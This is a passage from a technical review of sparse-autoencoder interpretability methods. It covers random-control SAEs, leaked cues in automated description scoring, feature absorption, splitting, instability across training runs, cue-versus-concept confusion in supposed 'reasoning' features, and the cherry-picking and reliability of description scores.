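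When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. But three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best design, TopK, recovered 43%. The most common 8% of the directions supply about 55% of all activations here, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing the rest. Uneven frequencies can't be the whole explanation, though, because when all directions were equally common, a design called BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200. It had found a different set of directions that reconstructed the data fairly well. TopK recovered nearly all of the true directions in this easier test.

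Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones that had random parts. Most of these experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. There were three controls:

- Frozen decoder: each feature's direction is random and never changes.
- Soft-frozen decoder: training can adjust the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
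- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which text activates a feature are random, and training can adjust only the activation threshold and the direction.

In the main results, the controls scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score is a detection score, based on 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature. Sparse probing measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature, on tasks such as sentiment and news topics. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language Parisians speak.

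These numbers come from different controls, and none of the three did well on everything. The table gives the results for the BatchTopK design.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gap in interpretability is probably also real. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and estimated that a difference of at least 0.016 on a similar interpretability score is reliable. Training seems to improve SAEs, but much less than we would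 expect if the tests measured how many true features an SAE finds.

Which part of the SAE is random matters for descriptions, because the encoder determines when a feature fires. With a frozen or soft-frozen decoder, the encoder could still learn freely, so good descriptions are not so surprising. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. That is a lot for random activation patterns, but far from matching a trained SAE, whose average score was 0.90.

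The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ in a direction chosen by training, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the permitted directions have practically no chance of including any given true feature, but a permitted direction can still have a large component along one. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduced the trained component to 0.31 but lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the freedom to learn directions doesn't fully explain the score.

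The probing result applies to classifiers trained on features, since sparse probing builds a small classifier of this kind. An accurate classifier doesn't show that its features are the network's own, because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some of the tens of thousands of features will correlate with almost any class by chance. Probing accuracy is still informative, since in Chanin's tests on synthetic data, SAEs that had recovered the true features better also tended to have higher probing accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. Interpretability scores haven't been tested this way, because synthetic features have no text to describe.

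For a classifier trained on features, it may not matter whether the features are the network's own, since each feature's contribution is exact either way. The problem is greater when someone trains an SAE on an existing neural classifier and presents the descriptions as the concepts the classifier uses. Quite different SAEs can give high-scoring descriptions of the same activations, so a high score doesn't show which set of features, if any, the classifier uses. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluations and don't conclude that SAEs fail.

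### Rules that ignore the description

Both controls depend on the assumption that a high score reflects a good description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested that assumption on the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small, using 500 random features and 1,001 scoring runs. Chen found that a rule with no access to the description or the text distinguished correct markings from wrong ones better than the language models did.

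Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. This rule works because of how the software prepares the passages. It crops each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token 91.3% of the time. It then marks the tokens with strong activations, nearly always including the ninth. In non-activating passages, the software marks randomly chosen positions, but it resets the random number generator each time, so the same positions keep recurring, and they almost never include the ninth.

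Even the number of marks gives the answer away. Non-activating passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones 1.9, because the software bases the first number on all active tokens but marks only the stronger ones in activating passages. A rule that only counts marks scores 0.969. Chen shows that the best balanced accuracy any rule can get from the marks alone is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \text{TV}),$$

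where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the marks follow the same distribution in both kinds of passage and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap at all. To remove the cue, the software would have to mark non-activating passages in the same pattern as activating ones, which brings every such rule down to 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but did not build the test.

The 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's current code and had to infer which version was in use. If the positions in non-activating passages were instead random each time, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule's result is more certain because it doesn't depend on those positions.

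Other pipelines have different cues. The current version of Paulo and colleagues' software doesn't centre the passages by default, but it always marks the same position in non-activating ones, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. The software also reuses 10 of the explainer's passages among the 50 activating test passages for each feature. In OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL neurons, each test set lists the five top-activating passages first. Simply predicting activity throughout those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

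A cue in the data doesn't mean that the scorers used it. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages. In the fuzzing data, Chen looked at the few items where the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer. Three language models accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 activating passages whose ninth token was unmarked, and rejected all five non-activating passages whose ninth token was marked. This is weak evidence that they did not use the ninth-token cue. It is less clear whether the scorers used the number of marks, because they did somewhat better on features where the counting rule also did better. Heap and colleagues' experiment with random embeddings is some evidence against reliance on such cues. They based their scoring on the same family of software, and if their scorer had relied mainly on these cues, the meaningless features should have scored well above chance too.

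A scorer trained on such data is a greater worry because it can do well without descriptions. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on Neuronpedia's cropped passages, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the actual activations on new features. The same model trained without descriptions reached 0.438, 83% as high. On passages without the position cue, the correlation for the model trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

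To test whether descriptions carry real information, Chen made cleaner passages for 49 features, using 64-token windows of ordinary web text with the strongest activation at a random position. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, predicted the activations from the descriptions with a correlation of 0.331. The correlation was 0.013 when Jev was given other features' descriptions instead. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Most of Jev's score came from picking out the right tokens within a passage rather than from recognising which passages were on the right topic.

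A fuzzing score of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence for premise 1 on its own, but a large drop after shuffling is good evidence that the description contains information specific to its feature. Anyone explaining a classifier could run this check on the dozen features they intend to show. The check does not prove that a description is precise, since even "something about sport" would score higher than a random description for a feature that fires on match statistics.

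The ranking of features seems more stable than the scores themselves. Jev's average fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on the clean ones, though the passages also differed in length and composition. But the features that scored highest on one set mostly scored high on the other (rank correlation 0.73). Chen's test did not show that the position cue changes the ranking, but with 49 features and one scorer, it could have missed a partial effect.

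### Scoring features without describing them

A low score can mean either that the description is poor or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) separate the two by leaving the description out, as Tian and colleagues do. In their main test, intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five passages, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the one that does not. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The intruder activates a different feature and has about as many marked tokens as the real examples, which should weaken the counting cue that Chen found.

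Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves for 105 features from SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the other passages had the strongest activations. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, but less than 30% of the time for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83, though it was usually less accurate. The human scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores, but only at 0.48 with detection scores. Even if fuzzing has flaws, it seems to pick out features whose activating passages look alike to people.

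Another experiment used five passages that all activate the same feature. When four had activations from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified the weak one 51% of the time. If features were either on or off and responded to only one thing, the model should have done no better than chance, which is 20%. This result supports the concern about classifiers, like Gallifant and colleagues', that can count weak activations as much as strong ones.

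Paulo and Belrose also propose a test that needs less compute. A small embedding model turns passages into vectors, and the test checks whether the vectors for passages that activate the feature lie close together. Its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.42 before fine-tuning for this purpose and at 0.78 after.

Both tests help decide what to do about a bad description in an explanation of a classifier. If people can easily find the intruder, the feature has a recognisable pattern, and a better prompt or a few example passages may convey it. If they can't, rewriting the description is unlikely to help, and the classifier has an input that nobody can yet explain. Neither test shows what a network has learned, since a random network's feature for the word "tasks" would presumably pass intruder detection easily.

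## Features that respond to several things, or to a cue beside the concept

A feature description can score well and still mislead anyone who uses it to explain a classifier. It may name only one of the things the feature responds to, or name a concept when the feature responds to a cue that usually appears with that concept.

### Strong activations and total contribution

Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 in 100 documents on topic A and at strength 2 in 900 documents on an unrelated topic B. An explainer given only the strongest passages receives only passages about A, so its description names A and omits B.

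| Topic | Documents | Activation | Total activation | Share of total | Share of squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 36% | 74% |
| B | 900 | 2 | 1,800 | 64% | 26% |

A linear classifier applies the same weight to the feature whether it fires on A or B, so B accounts for 64% of the feature's total contribution. If the classifier uses only whether the feature fired, B's share rises to 90%.

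A description may score well even if it misses most of the documents on which the feature fires. Suppose the feature fires on 1,000 of 100,000 documents, and the description covers only the 100 in A, which account for 74% of the total squared activation. If a scorer predicts activation on A and nowhere else, its predictions correlate with the true activations at 0.86, roughly the square root of 0.74, because correlation depends on squared activations. Recall, however, is only 10%.

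The description correctly explains the feature's contribution to a verdict on a document about A, and that contribution is five times as large as on a document about B. But it doesn't accurately summarize what the feature does across all documents.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how the accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 test images. On average, the 100 images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's effect, and the top 10% of images accounted for 31%. One neuron fires most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dog-like animals. SAE features are inactive on most inputs, so strong activations probably account for more of their effect, but the ResNet-50 results are still a reason to be wary of descriptions based on a handful of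 top examples.

The features with the most activation may also be the hardest to describe. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of all the activation there:

$$\rho_i = \frac{|z_i|}{\sum_j |z_j|}$$

In a study of hundreds of SAEs, most with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input in the median SAE, and more than 30% in some. These dominant features were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more often had near-duplicates. An average interpretability score over all features is therefore a poor guide to the dominant ones. A feature's influence on a classifier also depends on the classifier's weights, but a feature that supplies much of the activation can easily end up on a list of strong features.

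A quick way to check whether a feature responds to several things is to look at its weak activations separately. The tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built for their news classifier groups articles by the feature's highest activation in each article and plots the average probability of each class in every group. For a feature that fires on sports statistics, the network gives Sports a high probability at all levels of activation. If the probability dropped at weak activations, the feature might be responding to something else in those articles. The plot can miss a feature that responds to two sports topics, though, because both belong to the same class.

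### Top passages change with the dataset

A polysemantic unit can also seem to have a single meaning because the texts used to examine it contain only one of the things it responds to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this with neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

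Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that activated a BERT neuron most strongly. Both found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Across four collections of text, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions in BERT's activation space had patterns about as often as neurons did (27 of 33).

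Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to geometry. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to one another, and so similar, whether or not the direction means anything, and they differ from one collection to another.

These were neurons and random directions, not SAE features. SAE features are trained to be sparse, which is meant to reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. The feature for vehicle maintenance, for example, fired on heart valves. The remedy is to describe a feature using the kind of documents the classifier will sort, and to repeat this on a second collection before claiming that the description holds more widely.

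### Splitting and absorption

A list of feature descriptions can mislead even when each description is reasonable, because of how the SAE has divided the concepts. In splitting, a concept that one feature covers in a small SAE is spread over several features in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that fire on words beginning with a given letter. In one SAE, they found two for L, one for the capital and one for the lower case.

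Splitting a concept across several features makes it look less important. In an invented sports classifier, a feature for match statistics contributes 1.2 on average and ranks first. A larger SAE replaces it with six features, for football, cricket, tennis and so on, each contributing 0.2 on average. A feature for company profits, which contributes 0.5 on average, now ranks above all six. The classifier may depend on match statistics exactly as before, but someone who reads only a short list of the top features won't see that.

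Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature doesn't fire on certain examples because a more specific feature has taken over its role. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that appeared to detect words starting with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", which activated a feature for the word "short" instead.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{v}$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "short" contains $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature points along $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ instead, one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. The "starts with S" feature then must not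 activate on "short", or the reconstruction would include $\mathbf{u}$ twice.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one property occurred only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed the general one into the specific one. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a formula for when absorption gives a lower training loss. In 12 of 16 settings, SAEs trained on synthetic data switched to absorption within one step of the predicted sparsity budget.

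Absorption also has consequences in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and set features to zero one at a time. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. It no longer had a significant effect after they removed its component along the "starts with S" direction, so that component was responsible. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs.

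For example, in the explanation of a linear probe that detects words starting with S, the "short" feature has only about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the probe, so it gets about a fifth of the weight. But on the word "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main feature usually does, so it contributes about as much. It would be near the bottom of a list sorted by weight, and its description is the word "short", with no reference to spelling.

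Absorption could also hide a reason that matters to an applicant. Suppose a loan classifier has a feature described as "mentions of a nationality", and a feature for the word "Nigerian" has absorbed part of it. The nationality feature then contributes nothing on a Nigerian applicant's form, and an auditor who checks only that feature would wrongly conclude that nationality played no part in the decision.

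### Different SAEs, different lists

Splitting and absorption both depend on the size and sparsity of the SAE, so the list of features depends on choices that have nothing to do with the classifier. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether some size yields a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. They moved features between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer. Some features from the larger SAE improved the smaller one's reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had lacked some information. Others duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and could replace similar features in it.

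Larger SAEs also merged features. For example, if every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, a small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A large SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time, which the sparsity penalty favours. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first to find such combinations. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and other components.

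A classifier that relies on the Einstein feature may therefore be using only one of its parts. If the task is to find texts about science, the classifier probably gives the feature weight because of its scientist component. The description "Einstein" then accurately describes what activates the feature, but not why the classifier uses it.

Even two SAEs of the same size can differ, because training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on a layer of Llama 3 8B with identical data and settings but different random seeds. SAEs with 131,000 features had only 30% of them in common.

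In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement in a smaller model. They trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, and counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in no more than 5% of them. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. SAEs with the ordinary L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

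Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features were also more often about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features. But these effects concern next-token prediction, and a classifier that detects machine-written text, for example, might rely on these surface traits.

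Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of the activation space. The SAEs seem to divide this shared region in different ways. A feature that is missing from a second run may therefore still reflect real structure in the activations, but its boundaries, and hence its description, may be arbitrary.

When two auditors each train an SAE on the same classifier and report different concepts, the features that both runs find are more credible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of features stable across runs collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though descriptions of that model's features could still score well. Stability isn't sufficient evidence either, because absorption lowers the training loss and so probably recurs from one run to the next.

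### When concept and cue coincide

A feature's description can name the wrong thing even when the feature is stable and responds to only one thing. Suppose that texts with step-by-step reasoning nearly always contain the phrase "let's", and other texts hardly ever do. The explainer might describe a feature that fires on the reasoning texts as "reasoning" or as "the phrase 'let's'". Only texts that have reasoning without "let's", or "let's" without reasoning, can show which description is right.

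| Text | If the feature detects reasoning | If it detects "let's" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with "let's" | fires | fires |
| Reasoning without "let's" | fires | silent |
| "Let's" without reasoning | silent | fires |
| Neither | silent | silent |

Suppose that of 1,000 test passages, 200 contain both reasoning and the word "let's", 796 contain neither, two contain only reasoning and two contain only "let's". If the feature detects "let's", the description "let's" has a precision and recall of 1, and the description "reasoning" has a precision and recall of 0.99. A scorer that misjudges even a few passages can't tell the two descriptions apart. If the test has no passages with reasoning but not "let's", or "let's" but not reasoning, both descriptions get the same score on every measure.

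If the directions $\mathbf{u}$ for reasoning and $\mathbf{v}$ for "let's" always occur together in the same proportion, the SAE cannot separate them either, because the activations contain only their sum and one feature reconstructs it perfectly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that if two true features always co-occur, no training based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

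If a classifier relies on "let's", an author can change the verdict by deleting a word, but if it relies on reasoning, the author has to rewrite the argument. Close negatives help to decide between the two descriptions, but they test only the third row of the table. Testing the second row requires paraphrases that keep the concept and remove the cue.

### Why sparsity may favour the cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to expect cues even when the network represents both. A cue such as the word "wait" looks much the same each time, so a single direction can represent it. Reasoning takes many forms, which vary in wording, order and steps, so its representation may spread over many directions. Ma and colleagues model the activation vector of a reasoning text as

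$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue, $a$ is its strength, and $\mathbf{g}$ is a random vector spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, whose squared length averages 1. They assume an ideal SAE whose features already point along all $k$ directions. Without a sparsity penalty, it would reconstruct $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly.

With the penalty $\lambda$, the best activation for each direction is its true size minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if it is smaller than that. (This version of the model lets activations be negative, and shrinks them toward zero in the same way.) The cue is one large component, so it loses a little and survives. The rest consists of many small components, most of which fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on how much of it survives, on average:

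$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so that the cue and the rest start with equal strength. The cue keeps an activation of 0.75, or 56% of its squared size. If the rest is spread over 25 directions, at most 29% of its squared size remains, and if it is spread over 100, at most 1.4% remains. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

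The theorem shows how an SAE could represent a cue instead of the reasoning itself, but it doesn't establish that this happens in practice. It takes the feature directions as given, whereas a real SAE learns them, and it assumes that the variation among reasoning texts has no structure. Real texts probably contain recurring kinds of reasoning, such as checking an answer or considering a counterexample, and an SAE might learn a feature for each. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments.

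### Testing "reasoning" features

Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, which combined six language models with different layers, two collections of reasoning texts and, in two cases, other ways to rank features. One collection contains worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and the other contains answers to general questions with explicit reasoning. For each configuration, they selected up to 100 features whose activation differed most between the reasoning texts and ordinary web text. Other researchers had used similar contrasts to identify "reasoning features".

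They then inserted the tokens that most activate a feature, usually three of them, into 64-token passages of web text. Prepending the tokens was usually enough, and keeping their normal context made little difference. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation, and kept the strongest result from eight ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded with at least a small effect ($d \ge 0.2$). In the other eight configurations, the share ranged from 43% to 96%.

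The headline range overstates the result because it uses the lower threshold. With a threshold for a large effect ($d \ge 0.8$), the range in the main configurations is 23% to 66%, and no more than 8% of the features in the two Gemma 2 models reached that threshold. Choosing the best of eight methods also raises the percentages, but only slightly, because chance alone would rarely produce an effect of 0.2 with 500 passages in each group.

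Ma and colleagues report activation levels for only one configuration. In it, inserting three tokens into each passage raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text. So the inserted tokens reproduced the strong activations much better than the typical ones.

Inserted tokens had little or no effect on the remaining features, so these seemed to respond to context. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of them from each configuration and had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, propose what each feature detects. The model then wrote texts to refute the idea that the feature detects reasoning. Some contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and counted as counterexamples if they raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on reasoning texts. Others paraphrased the reasoning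 texts that activated the feature most strongly, and counted as counterexamples if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, and neither did any of the 126 tested in the others. Gemini found its counterexamples in a median of two rounds out of a possible ten.

One feature fired on a plan for multiplying 63 by 400 in steps. It also fired strongly on instructions for packing china, in which the writer wraps plates "separately" and cups "individually". It did not fire on a paraphrase of the plan that explained shortcuts for multiplying large numbers. Another feature fired when a solution to a subtraction problem about stickers began with "Initially, I need to", but not when the same calculation appeared in the third person.

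For six combinations of model and layer, Ma and colleagues also compared the 100 features selected with the mathematics texts to the 100 selected with the general questions. Only 11 to 32 features appeared on both lists. If the method found features for reasoning in general, the overlap should have been larger. Similarly, the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT changed with the dataset.

They also amplified three of the features in a small test. Scores on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and scores on competition mathematics fell for two features and stayed the same for the third. This is weak evidence about what the features represent, since strongly amplifying almost any direction can disrupt a model.

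### Whether the criteria are too strict

To pass, a feature must fire on reasoning in any wording and stay inactive on everything else, even when a language model searches for counterexamples. A feature that tracks reasoning in 95% of ordinary documents could therefore fail. The search does not estimate how often the feature misses the concept or fires without it in the documents a classifier sorts, which is what matters for the classifier. Ma and colleagues also do not report testing the procedure on a feature already known to track an abstract concept, so a result of zero may be partly because no feature could pass the test.

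Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Deciding how to pack china so that it doesn't break is a kind of practical reasoning, even if it isn't mathematics. Some paraphrases leave out content from the original. One original text described how the writer looked for current trends in AI, but its paraphrase only stated the trends, so a feature for working through a problem should not activate on it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) points out that some features may properly encode details of wording, so failing to activate on a paraphrase does not make them bad features.

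That objection still supports the main conclusion. If a feature detects first-person planning phrases, then "first-person planning phrases" is the correct description, and it is a mistake to call it a reasoning feature because it fires more on reasoning texts. Picking features by how well they separate two classes, and then naming them after the classes, is the same mistake. An explainer that reads the passages may do better, but it too will sometimes give the more impressive description.

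The most important objection is that a group of features, rather than a single one, may represent a concept. Ma and colleagues say their experiments do not rule this out. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gives the objection some support. It measures the overlap between the features active in Gemma 3 27B on two related sentences, dividing the number active on both by the number active on either. The overlap averaged 0.50 when the language changed but the script stayed the same. Even an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which differ in script, language and wording, shared features. The paper concludes that the features appear to encode meaning that largely survives such a change.

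A linear classifier can track a concept much more closely than any of its individual features does. Suppose it gives positive weights to 20 features, each of which fires on a different phrase common in reasoning. A paraphrase that avoids one phrase is likely to use another, so the classifier's score may hardly change. A list of 20 accurate cue descriptions would then make the classifier look more superficial than it is. A researcher can test for this by paraphrasing whole documents and checking whether the score changes, instead of examining one feature at a time.

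### Descriptions with more than one part

When a feature responds to several things, the simplest improvement is to list them all in its description. In the example with topics A and B, the description "A strongly, B weakly" predicts every activation, and a reader learns that most of the contribution comes from the weak responses to B.

Oikarinen and Weng build descriptions of this kind for image neurons. They predict a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of concepts,

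$$\hat a(x) = \sum_j w_j\,P(c_j \mid x),$$

where $P(c_j \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_j$. They fit the weights over the whole range of activations and add a concept only if it improves the prediction enough. The description of the neuron for snow and dog-like animals begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. To evaluate a description, they put its predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones and checked how well the network still worked. On this test, their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods.

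*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) similarly gives a unit in a language model several descriptions and scores each one. It also gives the unit a polysemanticity score, which is high when the descriptions have little in common, so a reader who sees a high score knows not to trust a single phrase. For example, one unit of GPT-2 XL responds to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences or opinions, and to indefinite articles before nouns.

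Adding parts to a description does not solve the problem of cues, because the description could include both "reasoning" and "let's" without indicating which one the feature needs. Counterexamples show which one it needs. After its tests, Gemini described the feature from the china example as responding to words for handling things individually, such as "separately", within a step-by-step structure, whether the task is mental or physical. A reader can tell from this description which words to change and which changes of subject will make no difference.

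Describing each feature with several concepts makes an explanation longer. Oikarinen and Weng allow up to ten weighted concepts per neuron, so an explanation of a classifier's twelve strongest features could contain as many as 120.

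## Choosing which features to show

Every explanation of a classifier shows only a few of its features. Authors cherry-pick when they show the features that best support their claim, and readers then take those features as typical.

Suppose a share $q$ of all features have sensible descriptions, and authors show each of these with probability $s$ and each of the others with probability $t$. The share of sensible descriptions among those shown is then roughly

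$$\frac{qs}{qs + (1-q)t}.$$

If $s$ and $t$ are equal, this is $q$, and the selection is a fair sample. If only 20% of the features have sensible descriptions but authors are ten times as likely to show those, 71% of the descriptions shown will look sensible. If $t$ is zero, all of them will, whatever $q$ is. Kerrigan and colleagues' SAE has 6,144 features, so even if only 1% of its descriptions made sense, there would be enough to fill five lists of twelve. Authors can select this way without meaning to mislead, for instance by skipping features that would take too long to explain.

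### Forms of cherry-picking

The simplest form of selection is to leave out features whose descriptions make no sense. Suppose authors list a classifier's top twelve features by average contribution, and the second, fifth and ninth have descriptions like "various tokens in technical text". If the authors replace those three with the next three in the ranking, readers see twelve plausible concepts and don't learn that the second-strongest influence on the classifier is unexplained.

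Every description's score depends partly on luck, and the highest scores usually reflect more good luck than the rest. Choosing the features whose descriptions score best therefore favors lucky scores, even though it seems more objective.

Authors can also choose the features that best separate the classes, which is often what readers want, and then keep the description of each that sounds most like the task. A less flattering description may fit the feature better, as with the "reasoning" features that Ma and colleagues tested.

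Finally, authors can run the procedure with several explainers, layers or SAEs and publish only one result. If the results differ only by normally distributed noise, the best of five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty 1.87. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that if they had built classifiers from many SAEs and kept the one that did best on the test data, they might have wrongly concluded that SAE features beat the original activations. They made the choice on separate validation data instead. SAE features did best on that data in 14 of 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered average performance on the test data.

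A filter that authors fix in advance and apply to every feature is not cherry-picking. Dugan and colleagues, for example, use a fixed threshold of 0.7 for description scores in their detectors. If authors discard poorly described features before they train the classifier, they can leave those features out of the explanation without omitting anything the classifier uses. But if they only remove the features from the printed list, the classifier still uses them. Even if authors filter before training, some features pass by luck.

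### How repeatable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much luck there is. They scored descriptions of features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity (the measure from FADE that falls when unrelated passages activate a feature strongly). They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one thing at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of ten passages shown to the explainer, the explainer itself, or the wording of a finished description.

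Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and 0 means that the differences between features' scores are only noise. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. By convention, a value below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

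| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its detection score, but drawing a new sample of passages changes it a lot. For one feature, five samples led to almost identical descriptions, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The explainer had found the same pattern each time, so the noise must have come from the scoring.

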